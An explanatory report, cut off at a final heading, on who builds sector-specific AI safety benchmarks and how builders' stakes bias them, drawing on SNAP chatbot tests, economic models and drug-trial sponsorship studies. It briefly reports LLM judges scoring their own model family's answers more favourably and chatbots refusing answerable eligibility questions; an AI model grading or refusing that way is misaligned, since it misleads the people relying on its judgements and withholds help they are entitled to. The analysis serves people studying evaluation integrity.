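# Who should build sector-specific AI safety evaluations, and how conflicts of interest distort them

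## What a sector-specific AI safety evaluation is and who can have a stake in it

A sector-specific AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system avoids the harms that matter in one field. In mental health care, it might check whether counselling chatbots miss signs of suicide risk. VERA-MH, from the American company Spring Health, is one such test. In law, an evaluation might check whether chatbots give the wrong filing deadline, and in public benefits, whether they tell eligible families not to apply. Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method that people use to compare systems.

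Hospitals, law firms and government agencies need the scores because they can seldom tell how safe a product is by looking. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) calls such a product a "credence good", economists' term for something whose quality the buyer cannot readily check, such as a mechanic's repair. But the companies with the most to gain from a good score often also have the expertise, data and money to write the test.

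### How it differs from other AI tests

A capability benchmark measures how well a system does a task, such as solving mathematics problems. A safety benchmark measures how much harm the system might do, and somebody has to decide what counts as harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. GPT-5 beats the much older GPT-2 on any measure of skill, yet a safety test may rank GPT-5 lower because it could help someone design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. Of the 210 safety benchmarks the paper reviews, 79% reduced safety to a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguished serious harms from lesser ones, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for how they separated them.

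Much safety testing also examines a general-purpose model apart from any particular use, for example by checking whether it will help with a cyberattack. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, found that tests that ignore who the user is can overrate the safety of advice for vulnerable people. They collected health and finance advice from three leading models and had a fourth model rate its safety twice, once for a generic user and once with details of the user's circumstances. For the most vulnerable users, the same advice fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") on a seven-point scale. Adding personal details to the question, as a real user might, did not close the gap. The researchers did not validate the rating model against a large set of human ratings, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but its direction held for all three models and both fields.

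Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a safety finding should apply to a defined service rather than to a model or a brand. The same model might screen job applicants in one office and draft emails in another, and perhaps only the first use needs an outside check.

### The choices a builder makes

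The builder of an evaluation is whoever decides what it measures and how it is scored. Suppose a US state plans to put a chatbot on its website to advise people about SNAP, the federal food benefit that states administer, and someone has to write a test for it. Real tests of AI on SNAP questions show what the builder would have to decide.

Whoever builds the evaluation decides which harms it counts. The chatbot could tell an eligible woman that she does not qualify, leaving her without food money, or tell an ineligible man that he does, leaving him owing the state for an overpayment. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) lists comparable harms in legal advice, including missed deadlines, filings in the wrong forum and reliance on another jurisdiction's law. A state agency watching its budget may care most about overpayments, and a claimants' group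 about wrongful refusals. If the builder leaves out either harm, later steps in the process are unlikely to add it.

Then someone writes the cases. *Public Benefits Bench*, first published by the testing company Vals AI in June 2026, has 459 SNAP questions, weighted towards problems claimants commonly have. Vals AI acknowledges that too few questions cover immigration and too many come from California and New York. The mix matters because difficulty varies widely by topic. Average pass rates ranged from 86.1% on certification periods (how long an award lasts before renewal) to 41.2% on denials, although those figures rest on two and three questions respectively. A builder who wanted the state's chatbot to look good could include more questions about certification periods and fewer about denials, without writing a misleading question.

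The rubric, the written criteria for scoring an answer, determines what the test rewards. *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, by Propel, a company that serves SNAP recipients, points out that a chatbot judged only on accuracy might refuse to answer at all, because eligibility depends on so many facts that users leave out. Propel therefore includes questions where refusing counts as a wrong answer. One is whether a jobless person with $10,000 in the bank is eligible, and the expected answer is no in Texas and yes in California.

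Answers that admit uncertainty are harder to score. In a sample conversation that Vals AI published, a user asked when unspent benefits expire in Missouri. The model replied that it could not find out which of two federal options Missouri had chosen, and advised planning for the stricter one. The reply met three of the five criteria. The evaluation's builder must decide whether "I could not confirm this" should gain or lose points, and a vendor whose chatbot often hedges has a stake in that decision.

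Having human experts apply the rubric is slow and expensive, so builders often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades in their place. Vals AI chose Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which agreed with SNAP experts on 80.6% of 124 criteria; the three other candidates came within two points of it. The choice of judge can bias the scores. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that LLM judges favour answers from their own model family even when the criteria are entirely objective, and that this shifted scores on a medical chat benchmark by up to 10 points. In another medical comparison, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names barely reduced this bias.

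Vals AI tested its candidate judges on 20 answers from GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, so the test could not show whether an Anthropic judge scores Anthropic's models too generously. Anthropic's models held the top two places in October 2026, though they may well have deserved to.

The builder also chooses which systems to compare and how to test them. On the SNAP questions, models averaged 28.2% when they had to answer immediately from memory and 58.4% when they could search the web and ask the user follow-up questions. A vendor that tested its own chatbot with these abilities against a rival's model without them could score about 30 points higher, even if both used the same underlying model.

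What score is good enough? In its June results Vals AI noted that no model had passed 70% and concluded that all of them fell short, but it had not yet sorted its questions by how much a wrong answer would cost the claimant. One way to make scores more meaningful is to weight them by real use. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are:

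calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

The same calculation works for wrong answers. If the state's chatbot gets 5% of questions about office hours wrong, and these make up 30% of all questions, it makes 0.05 × 0.30, or 15 errors per thousand questions. If it also gets 40% of questions about appeal deadlines wrong, and these make up 1% of all questions, it makes another 4 errors per thousand. Errors about office hours are more common, but a wasted bus trip is much less serious than a lost appeal. The formula leaves out severity, so the builder still has to decide how many wasted trips count as much as one lost appeal.

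The last stage is publication, when the builder, or whoever controls the results, decides whether to release a bad score and which analysis to show the public. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reran its analysis under many defensible sets of choices. For one arrangement of AI agents, 74.2% of those versions showed a significant improvement in safety and the rest did not, so a tester free to report only one version could have reported either a significant improvement or no significant improvement.

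Builders must also decide how many test items to release. Companies can train on public questions, so some builders keep held-out test items, which they do not publish. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, in *SNAP scenarios*, hold back 270 questions that researchers can request separately. Withholding items does not fully solve this problem. In a computer simulation by Dave and colleagues, private items narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Whatever the builder releases may end up in advertising, since, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues, benchmarks turn uncertain measurements into public claims about quality and safety.

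### Builder, runner, payer and publisher

Someone has to build the test, run the AI systems through it, pay for the work and decide what to publish. Vals AI built Public Benefits Bench with SNAP policy experts, ran it and published it, and the Center for Civic Futures, a nonprofit funder, supported the work. A chatbot vendor could fill all four roles itself. It could also have a respected university run the test and keep the other three roles, but readers would then learn little from the university's name about how the vendor had chosen the questions.

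*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes authority over a test's design from control of the money, computing power and model access the test needs. It divides design into setting the rules (what counts as harm, which scorer to use) and contributing tasks under others' rules. Kenya's AI Safety Institute, for example, wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for an international exercise in 2025, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Across twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed a test without controlling its resources were at most partly independent. So a builder with no stake of its own may still depend for these resources on someone who has one.

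The roles also overlap in practice. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that whoever interprets a result may need detailed knowledge of how the builder made the test. That gives the builder some say over what the score means, even after others take over running the test.

### The possible builders and what they stand to gain

Eight kinds of organization might plausibly write the SNAP test.

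| Builder | What it brings | Typical stake |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor (sells an AI product for the sector) | Knowledge of the product and its users | Wants its own product to pass |
| AI lab (develops general-purpose models) | Technical skill and full access to its models | Wants its models to rank high, and wants blame for errors to fall on whoever deployed them |
| Competitor | Knowledge of the trade | Gains if a rival fails, or if the test prizes features it already has |
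| Industry consortium | Shared costs and wide adoption | Prefers a test that all its members can pass |
| University | Research methods | Needs papers, grants and often free model access; may have a favourite theory |
| Professional body | Knowledge of good practice | Protects its members' jobs, fees and standing |
| Government | Legal powers and a public duty | Often runs the system itself, and wants savings without scandal |
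| Paid evaluator | Experience of many systems | Wants the next contract |

Companies do build tests of their competitors' systems, and some are open about it. *IBIB* (2026) was written entirely by employees of Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses. It ranks eleven outside systems, several of them from competitors. The paper discloses this and leaves out Iterate.ai's own products, but none of the companies had a chance to reply before publication.

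A paid evaluator can have a stake in more than the result of a single evaluation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for more auditing of AI companies. Three of its contributors work for Irregular, a firm that sells such audits, and the agenda states that its recommendations could enlarge Irregular's market. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that evaluators who depend on repeat business from AI companies have a reason to keep those customers happy. The same could be true of independent verification organizations, which a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems.

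Government can have a stake too. In the SNAP example, the state wants its chatbot to work. US states are adopting AI partly to cut caseworkers' workloads, with little evidence of safeguards, according to advocates quoted in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). A 2025 federal law also ties part of each state's SNAP costs to its error rate, so a state could lose money over some mistakes but perhaps not others. An agency may also depend on its vendor. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its own algorithmic system and failed to give the state auditor complete and timely records.

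Some stakes don't involve money. Many evaluators share friends, former employers and a way of thinking about AI risk with the staff of the labs they assess, and Kalkar and colleagues fear that this weakens scrutiny. A researcher who has spent ten years arguing that chatbots endanger the poor also has something to lose if an evaluation finds that one is safe.

### Conflict of interest, funding bias and capture

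A conflict of interest is a stake in the result that could influence a tester's judgement, whether or not it does. The standard account comes from medicine, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report. It separates a primary interest, such as valid research or patients' welfare, from secondary interests such as income, promotion or favours to friends. Most secondary interests are legitimate, but a conflict exists when circumstances create a risk that one of them will unduly influence a professional's judgement about the primary interest. The report's committee did not think money more corrupting than ambition or loyalty, but policies concentrate on it because it is easier to measure.

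Under this definition, a conflict of interest depends on a person's position. A former SNAP caseworker who now works for the chatbot's vendor has one from her first day, even if she writes the fairest test she can and every question turns out to be sound. Saying so doesn't accuse her of dishonesty. The committee left motives out of the definition because outsiders can rarely establish them, and a serious attempt to do so would be intrusive and slow. It added that people may be influenced without noticing. If that is right, the caseworker could sincerely believe she is being fair and still be influenced.

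The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* also treats perceived conflicts as no less important than actual ones. The National Academies committee disliked the contrast between perceived and actual conflicts, because it suggests that a conflict becomes actual only once someone gives in to it.

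Funding bias is the tendency of results to favour whoever paid for the study. It is a pattern across many studies, so nobody can identify it from a single favourable score, since the vendor's chatbot may have passed because it is good. Capture happens when a standard-setting or oversight body comes under the control of the parties it is supposed to constrain. If chatbot vendors came to dominate the committee that writes every state's SNAP test, that would be capture, even if no vendor had paid for any particular result.

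Measuring funding bias takes many comparable studies with different sponsors, and AI evaluation does not yet have them. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that ran until March 2026, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation were "only beginning to emerge". Researchers have studied what sponsors and member companies do in drug trials and technical standards committees, which have much longer records. That evidence applies to AI evaluation by analogy, to the extent that drug companies and chatbot vendors face the same temptations in choosing the comparison, the outcome and what to publish. The analogy is weaker where the work differs. A drug trial can take years to repeat, whereas running all the systems in *IBIB* cost $245.99, though outsiders cannot simply run it again because its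 test material is private.

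## Economic theory: how an interested party can bias an honest test

Economists have long studied what happens when a seller controls the evidence about its own product. Their models show how a vendor could bias an evaluation without misreporting any results. The vendor could choose a test that unsafe products sometimes pass, publish only the best of several scores, or give the most weight to whatever its own product does well.

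### Choosing what the test can detect

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants the right verdict. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if the chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report whatever he finds. Even so, he can get twice as many convictions as a perfect investigation would produce.

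The same arithmetic applies to AI products. Suppose an industry consortium writes the safety test for counselling chatbots. Of every 100 chatbots on the market, 30 are safe, and a clinic will accept any chatbot that is at least 50% likely to be safe. The clinic accepts none without a test and the 30 safe ones with a perfect test.

Now suppose the consortium writes a test that every safe chatbot passes and that 3/7 of the unsafe ones pass too, perhaps because it covers open statements of suicidal intent and leaves out veiled ones. The 30 safe chatbots pass, and so do 70 × 3/7 = 30 unsafe ones. A chatbot that has passed is then just likely enough to be safe:

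P(safe given a pass) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

So the clinic accepts 60 chatbots, half of them unsafe.

The clinic knows who wrote the test and why, and how many unsafe chatbots pass it. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge likewise knows that the prosecutor designed his investigation to get convictions. Disclosing the consortium's conflict of interest would therefore change nothing in this model, because the clinic already takes it into account.

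The clinic also gains nothing from the test. Without a test, it rejects all 100 chatbots and is right about 70 of them. With the consortium's test, it correctly accepts 30 and correctly rejects 40, so it is still right about 70. A perfect test would make it right about all 100. Patients may do worse than the clinic, since they end up talking to the 30 unsafe chatbots the clinic accepts.

How much the consortium can gain depends on how demanding the buyer is. As long as the buyer would reject an untested product, the largest share of products that any test can get accepted is

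share accepted = share that are safe / confidence the buyer requires

which gives 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% here. If the clinic insisted on 90% confidence, the most the consortium could get accepted would be about 33 chatbots in 100, and its test could let through only one unsafe chatbot in 21. A strict buyer gives even a self-interested builder a reason to write a good test. On the other hand, if 60% of chatbots were safe to begin with, the clinic would accept them all untested, and the consortium would do best to have no informative test.

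The model makes two strong assumptions about the builder, that it fixes the test design in advance and that it reports the result truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow think drug trials come close, because companies must submit trial designs to the US drug regulator beforehand and register trials before enrolling patients if they want to publish in major journals. A chatbot vendor can often change its test halfway through or keep quiet about it. That freedom doesn't help against fully rational buyers, because the paper proves that no form of communication can gain the builder more from them than the model allows. A real builder would also struggle to aim for exactly 3/7.

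The design that is best for the consortium never fails a safe product, so all its mistakes favour the sellers. An outsider could look for that pattern, but a simple pass mark is poor evidence of bias. *Coarse Grades* finds that a certifier trying to inform the public as fully as possible will always leave out some detail, and under plausible conditions will publish only a pass or a fail. A mediocre firm that would avoid an exact score may agree to a test that groups it with better firms, and the public learns more from the extra participation than it loses in detail.

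### Publishing the best of several scores

A vendor can also start from a fair test and exploit its noise. Suppose the test has ten equally defensible versions, with different samples of questions or different LLM judges, and each gives the chatbot's true score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. That is roughly the sampling error for a chatbot that gets 70% of 230 pass-or-fail questions right. The vendor runs all ten and publishes the highest score.

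The largest of ten random draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) is about 1.54 on average. The vendor's expected gain is therefore 1.54 × 3, or about 4.6 points, so the vendor of a chatbot with a true pass rate of 70% will report 74.6% on average. Most of the gain comes from the first few versions. Two versions give 1.7 points, five give 3.5, and a hundred give only 7.5. If sampling were the only source of error, a test with four times as many questions would halve the noise and therefore halve these gains.

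A few points' difference in score matters most near a pass mark. If the mark is 70%, a chatbot with a true score of 68% and the same 3 points of noise has about a 25% chance of passing any one version of a test, and about a 95% chance of passing at least one of ten.

These figures assume that the errors on the ten versions are independent. Versions that share most of their questions will tend to err together, and the gain shrinks:

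expected gain = 1.54 × 3 × √(1 − correlation between versions)

With a correlation of 0.75, the vendor gains 2.3 points instead of 4.6.

An engineer can bias a test in much the same way without planning to deceive anyone, by rerunning it after a disappointing score and stopping after a pleasing one. Dave and colleagues built this habit into their simulation of AI evaluation, where each developer's published score is the highest of all its noisy measurements so far and so can never fall. They chose that rule to represent how companies report scores, but did not measure how often companies report them this way.

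Someone who wants a bad result can publish the lowest of the ten scores instead, and the 70% chatbot then appears to score about 65.4%. A competitor has an obvious reason to do this, but an evaluator with nothing to sell might have one too. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that media attention rewards organizations for finding dramatic abilities in new models, and that a headline about a model doing something alarming is almost as good when the model does it 1% of the time as when it does it 50% of the time. He writes about tests of general-purpose models, but an alarming result about a counselling chatbot would probably attract just as much attention.

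### Shopping among honest testers

A vendor that hires outside testers can select among them in the same way. Suppose each tester reports honestly but passes an unsafe chatbot by mistake 10% of the time, the testers' mistakes are independent, and the vendor publishes only passing results. The vendor of an unsafe chatbot then has a 10% chance of getting at least one pass if it hires one tester, 19% if it hires two and 65% if it hires ten.

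Economists have analyzed this problem in credit ratings, where the company issuing a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it (the "issuer-pays" arrangement). *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) describes a 2009 model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which agencies always tell the truth, but issuers still benefit from shopping for a favorable rating. The noisier the agencies' information, the more issuers can take advantage of naive investors.

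Bolton and colleagues also allow the agencies to misreport what they find. In their model, an agency posts its fee, examines the investment and receives an imperfect signal of whether it is good or bad. It then shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, and otherwise it can turn to a second agency. Some investors recognize that ratings may be biased and adjust for it, while others take ratings at face value. The main deterrent to inflating ratings is that an agency loses some of its reputation when an investment it rated highly later defaults.

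They find that two competing agencies can serve investors worse than one. A second rating could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a favorable rating. Agencies inflate ratings more when more investors are trusting, when a failure is less likely to hurt their reputation, and when the issuer brings them a lot of business. In this model, charging the fee upfront, whatever the rating, removes the agency's reason to inflate. It does not stop the issuer from withholding a rating it dislikes, so a regulator would also have to require publication of every rating. Upfront fees may also leave the agency with less reason to do careful work.

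In one respect, chatbot evaluators may be under less pressure to be accurate than rating agencies. Bond investors notice a default, but if a chatbot misses a suicidal user, the evaluator that passed it may never hear about it. Buyers in this market also seem likely to be trusting. Bolton and colleagues point out that rules allowing managers to buy only well-rated investments give those managers less reason to check the ratings themselves. A procurement form that asks clinics for "an independent safety evaluation" could have the same effect.

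### Deciding how much each harm counts

Even if all the results are published and have almost no noise, somebody has to combine the scores. Suppose chatbot A scores 90 on recognizing a crisis and 60 on protecting privacy, and chatbot B scores 70 and 85.

| Weight on crisis recognition | Weight on privacy | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 81 | 74.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75 | 77.5 |
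| 0.3 | 0.7 | 69 | 80.5 |

A wins if crisis recognition gets more than about 56% of the weight; otherwise B wins. A's vendor can argue that crisis recognition should get 70% because a missed crisis may lead to a death. B's vendor can reply that few conversations involve a crisis, while nearly every user types something private. Both arguments are reasonable, and a panel with no stake in the result might choose either set of weights.

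This freedom is as useful to a competitor as to the vendor whose product is under test. B's vendor could publish a privacy-focused benchmark with sound questions and accurate scores, put a weight of 0.7 on privacy, and report that A trails by 11.5 points. It might never have to state any weights, because a simple average over 70 privacy questions and 30 crisis questions has them built in.

If A had scored higher than B on both criteria, no weighting would have put B ahead, and B's vendor would have had to find a new criterion that favoured its product. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has a lower total cost over its lifetime, fuel included. The chart may be correct, but a buyer who plans to move house in two years might care more about the purchase price.

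Benchmark weights can also change the products. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, benchmarks give reasoning and coding more weight than users' needs justify. They give communication too little weight early in a run and safety too little later. Developers who chase scores therefore invest in a different mix of abilities from the one their users need. The researchers set users' needs by hand, so their result is an untested hypothesis about real markets.

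Publishing A's and B's separate scores would let each clinic apply its own weights and ignore the builder's ranking, but the clinic would still depend on the builder's choice of what to measure.

### Could sceptical buyers force the truth out?

According to a well-known argument, sellers cannot hide much from sensible buyers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are inside, and he may be vague but may not lie. If he says there are "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because if there were seven he would have said seven and charged more. If he says nothing, she should assume the box is empty. His best policy is therefore to state the true number.

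Among chatbot vendors, the one with the best score publishes it to stand out. Clinics then think less of the vendors that stay silent, so the next best publishes too, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves that the seller in his model always discloses everything relevant if the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding information and acts in her own interest on what she hears.

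Scepticism can even deal with selective reporting. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few of the seller's many pieces of data. The seller shows her the most favourable ones, and she assumes that everything else is no better than the worst of those. Similarly, a clinic that knew a score was the best of ten could correct for this by subtracting 4.6 points.

The argument depends on several conditions holding at once, and at least one will often fail for clinics, law firms and benefits agencies. If they all held for AI products, the case for rules about publication would be weaker, because suspicion alone would get the results published.

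Buyers can infer a bad result from a seller's silence only if the seller knows the quality of the product and buyers know that he does. Suppose 50 of 100 vendors have never tested their chatbots, whose true scores average 70. Of the other 50, 40 have scored 75 and publish, while 10 have scored 50 and don't. The 60 silent vendors then average 66.7, so a clinic that reasons correctly will still overrate the ten bad chatbots by almost 17 points, because it can't tell them from the untested ones.

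Buyers must also be able to check and understand claims easily, as anyone can with the weight of a diamond. Grossman excludes cases such as a doctor explaining his ulcer research to a patient, who might need four years of medical school to follow it. A claim that a chatbot "recognizes 90% of crises" is closer to the ulcer research, because its meaning depends on which crises the builder included and how the rubric scored them. A clinic also usually cannot find out whether a vendor ran one version of a test or ten.

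Buyers also have to be suspicious enough when a seller stays silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment using a simple disclosure game. Participants with information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it otherwise. Many recipients weren't sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. A clinic that buys a chatbot once every few years gets hardly any feedback, although it may have professional advisers, which the participants lacked.

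Differences among buyers can also stop the unravelling. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when a product has several qualities and customers value them differently, a firm may prefer silence even if disclosure costs nothing and its product is good. That fits the case of A and B, where one clinic worries most about crises and another about privacy. Sellers often fail to disclose voluntarily, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review, treats the reason as a central theoretical question.

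Even perfect unravelling would reveal only the results that exist. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that if a sender can conceal results but not falsify them, and the receiver knows how the test works, the outcome is the same as if the sender had to report everything. The clinic would see every result of the consortium's test and still accept 30 unsafe chatbots. It could do better by refusing any chatbot that hadn't passed a test the clinic chose, but buyers don't have that option in the model. A state agency placing a large order might have the bargaining power to insist on such a test, but a small clinic probably would not.

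### What the models predict

The usual remedies should work better against selection than against the other two kinds of bias. If an outsider reruns a vendor's benchmark on fresh questions of the same type, a score that was the best of ten should fall by about 4.6 points on average. The rerun would not expose a lenient design or self-serving weights, because the same unsafe products would pass and A would still beat B by 81 to 74.5. Pre-registration, which means publicly recording a study's plan and the outcomes it will measure before running it, also makes selection harder, but a vendor can register a biased test and run it exactly as planned. Correcting the design or the weights requires giving someone other than the vendor a say in what the test measures.

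The models also predict that a vendor's own test will rarely fail its product unfairly, while a competitor's test will err toward failing it. Both biases should grow when the test is noisy and buyers are trusting.

These models cannot predict how large the biases are in practice. The 3/7, the ten versions and the 3 points of noise are all inputs, and nobody has measured them for most AI evaluations. The models also assume that the interested party cares about little besides a favourable result, although Bolton and colleagues include damage to its reputation. Real builders may have professional pride, worry about lawsuits or want to know whether their product is safe. Only data can show how far such motives restrain builders from biasing a test. Medical researchers have some for drugs, including records of trials whose results were never published in a journal.

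## Drug trials compared by sponsor

A drug company that sponsors a trial of its own product can usually choose the rival treatment, the doses and the outcome to measure, and it often decides whether to submit the result to a journal. Universities, hospitals and governments test many of the same drugs, so researchers can check whether the results depend on who paid. Their findings apply to AI evaluations only by analogy, but they measure biases that the economic models can only describe, and they concern real companies with reputations to lose.

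### Favourable results and favourable conclusions

The broadest comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, a review from Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers, each comparing company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding.

Company-funded studies were more likely than independent ones to find that the product worked, with a risk ratio of 1.27. If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, this ratio would mean that about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies did. The 95% confidence interval, which shows how uncertain the estimate is, runs from 1.17 to 1.37. It excludes 1, which would mean no difference, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

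The gap was similar for the researchers' conclusions, at 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). Company-funded studies were also less likely to have conclusions that matched their results (0.83, 0.70 to 0.98), although only six papers examined this.

Cochrane found no difference between company-funded studies and others in how well they randomized patients, concealed who would get which treatment, or kept track of people who dropped out. Company-funded studies did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and assessors from knowing who received what. A reader who graded each study with a standard checklist would therefore have rated the company-funded studies at least as highly as the others. Someone who grades AI benchmarks by checklist could miss a vendor's bias in the same way.

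The evidence on harms is much weaker. The risk ratio for favourable harms results was 1.37, with a confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93, so company-funded studies might find their products safe a third less often than independent studies, or almost three times as often. Only four papers contributed, and Cochrane rated their evidence as very low quality. This is a serious gap in the analogy, because AI safety evaluations look for harm. Companies may want to hide harms at least as much as they want to show benefits, but a study too small to detect a rare harm will look reassuring whoever pays for it.

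### Do companies simply fund better drugs?

A company will spend its research money on drugs it expects to succeed, so its trials could come out well more often even without any bias.

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues collected trials that directly compared newer antipsychotics from different companies. They removed the drugs' names and doses from 30 abstracts of company-funded trials and gave them to two doctors who didn't know the sponsors. The doctors judged which drug each abstract favoured, and in 27 of the 30 it was the sponsor's. The result was similar for peer-reviewed articles, at 19 of 21.

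Some of these results contradict each other. Eli Lilly funded five trials of its drug Zyprexa (olanzapine) against Janssen's Risperdal (risperidone), and Zyprexa won all five, according to California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company’s Treatments*. Janssen funded four trials of the same two drugs, and Risperdal won three. Sponsors testing only the drugs they expect to win can't explain both results, because Zyprexa and Risperdal can't each be better than the other. But the doctors were rating abstracts, where authors tend to put their best findings, so the 27 of 30 figure might reflect wording more than data.

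*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares the results of trials that tested the same drugs but had different funders. Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and spent years testing it against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

Oostrom assembled 509 published randomized, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics and compared trials of the same drugs under different sponsors. For example, in trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that involved its maker, 47% of patients on the drug improved substantially, against 31% on placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In trials that did not involve its maker, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The estimated effect of sponsorship is the difference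 between the two advantages, which is 14 points for paroxetine. The estimated effect was positive in 31 of the 42 drug combinations that Oostrom could compare this way.

The main analysis pools all the pairs:

reported efficacy = β × sponsored + average for that drug in that pairing + controls + noise

Here "sponsored" is 1 if the drug's maker was involved and 0 if not, so β is the boost a drug gets from its maker's involvement. The second term accounts for how good the drug is against that particular rival. Oostrom uses it to answer the objection: a company that funds only excellent drugs does not raise β, because each drug is compared with itself.

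The boost from sponsorship was 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average advantage of 0.35 over the placebo or the weakest drug in the trial. A sponsored drug was also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant benefit, from a base of 24%, and 28 points more likely to come first in its trial, from a base of 39%.

Oostrom found that the objection is partly right. Companies fund more effective drugs than governments and universities do, and test them against weaker competitors. Earlier studies that compared all company trials with all other trials did not separate these two differences from the effect of sponsorship.

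Timing could still distort the comparison. Companies tend to test a drug early, and regulators approve drugs that have just done well, perhaps by luck, so later trials might show weaker results regardless of who paid for them. Controlling for the time since approval reduced the effect only to 0.14, and using only trials from after approval reduced it to 0.15. Giving more weight to larger trials reduced it further, to 0.10, and looking at antipsychotics alone reduced it to 0.09, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

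The effect looked larger when company-funded trials were compared only with each other (0.25) than when they were compared with trials that no drug maker had sponsored (0.16). The estimates are too imprecise to be sure of this difference, but it fits what the economic models predict about tests by competitors.

### Results that never appeared

Sponsors may have designed trials to favour their drugs, or run fair trials and withheld the bad results. Oostrom looked for slanted designs first. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same two drugs were similar in length, dose, number of patients and how ill the patients were. Adjusting for these features barely changed the effect of sponsorship. She also estimated which features made each drug look good and whether sponsors had favoured them. This explained about 4% of the effect, though the true share could be as high as 45%. Sponsors could also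 have used features that the data didn't cover, such as choosing patients who were likely to keep taking their pills.

The evidence for selective publication was stronger. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials. When a sponsored drug's advantage was one standard deviation larger, its trial was 15 percentage points more likely to be published. For unsponsored drugs, the increase was 3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

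Adding the 77 unpublished trials reduced the effect by 20%, but many more were probably missing. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in Oostrom's data, which suggests that about four trials took place for every one she could see. The effect would fall by about half if three more trials were missing for each unpublished trial in the data, and by about 90% if three more were missing for every trial, published or not. Both estimates depend on the missing trials resembling the unpublished ones Oostrom found, and she calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

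The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies that seek approval for a drug to report all their mid- and late-stage trials of it. In 2008, Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the versions published in journals. The FDA had judged about half of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published, as Ioannidis (2008) recounts in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. Most of the rest were either not published or were presented as positive. The average benefit was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals, compared with 0.31 in the FDA's files. All the drugs looked better in the journals, by amounts that varied widely.

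*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported all 15 of the positive trials and 7 of the 15 others (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). They overstated the average benefit by 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs, and there was no reporting bias for the two newest drugs.

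Six of the remaining eight trials were never published. The other two, both of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine, had each failed. Their sponsor published them together in one positive article that used a different statistical method for patients who dropped out. The article reported the separate failures, but on the fifth page of its results section. An AI vendor could do something similar by combining two benchmarks that its chatbot had failed and changing how it counted unfinished conversations.

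### What changed after pre-registration

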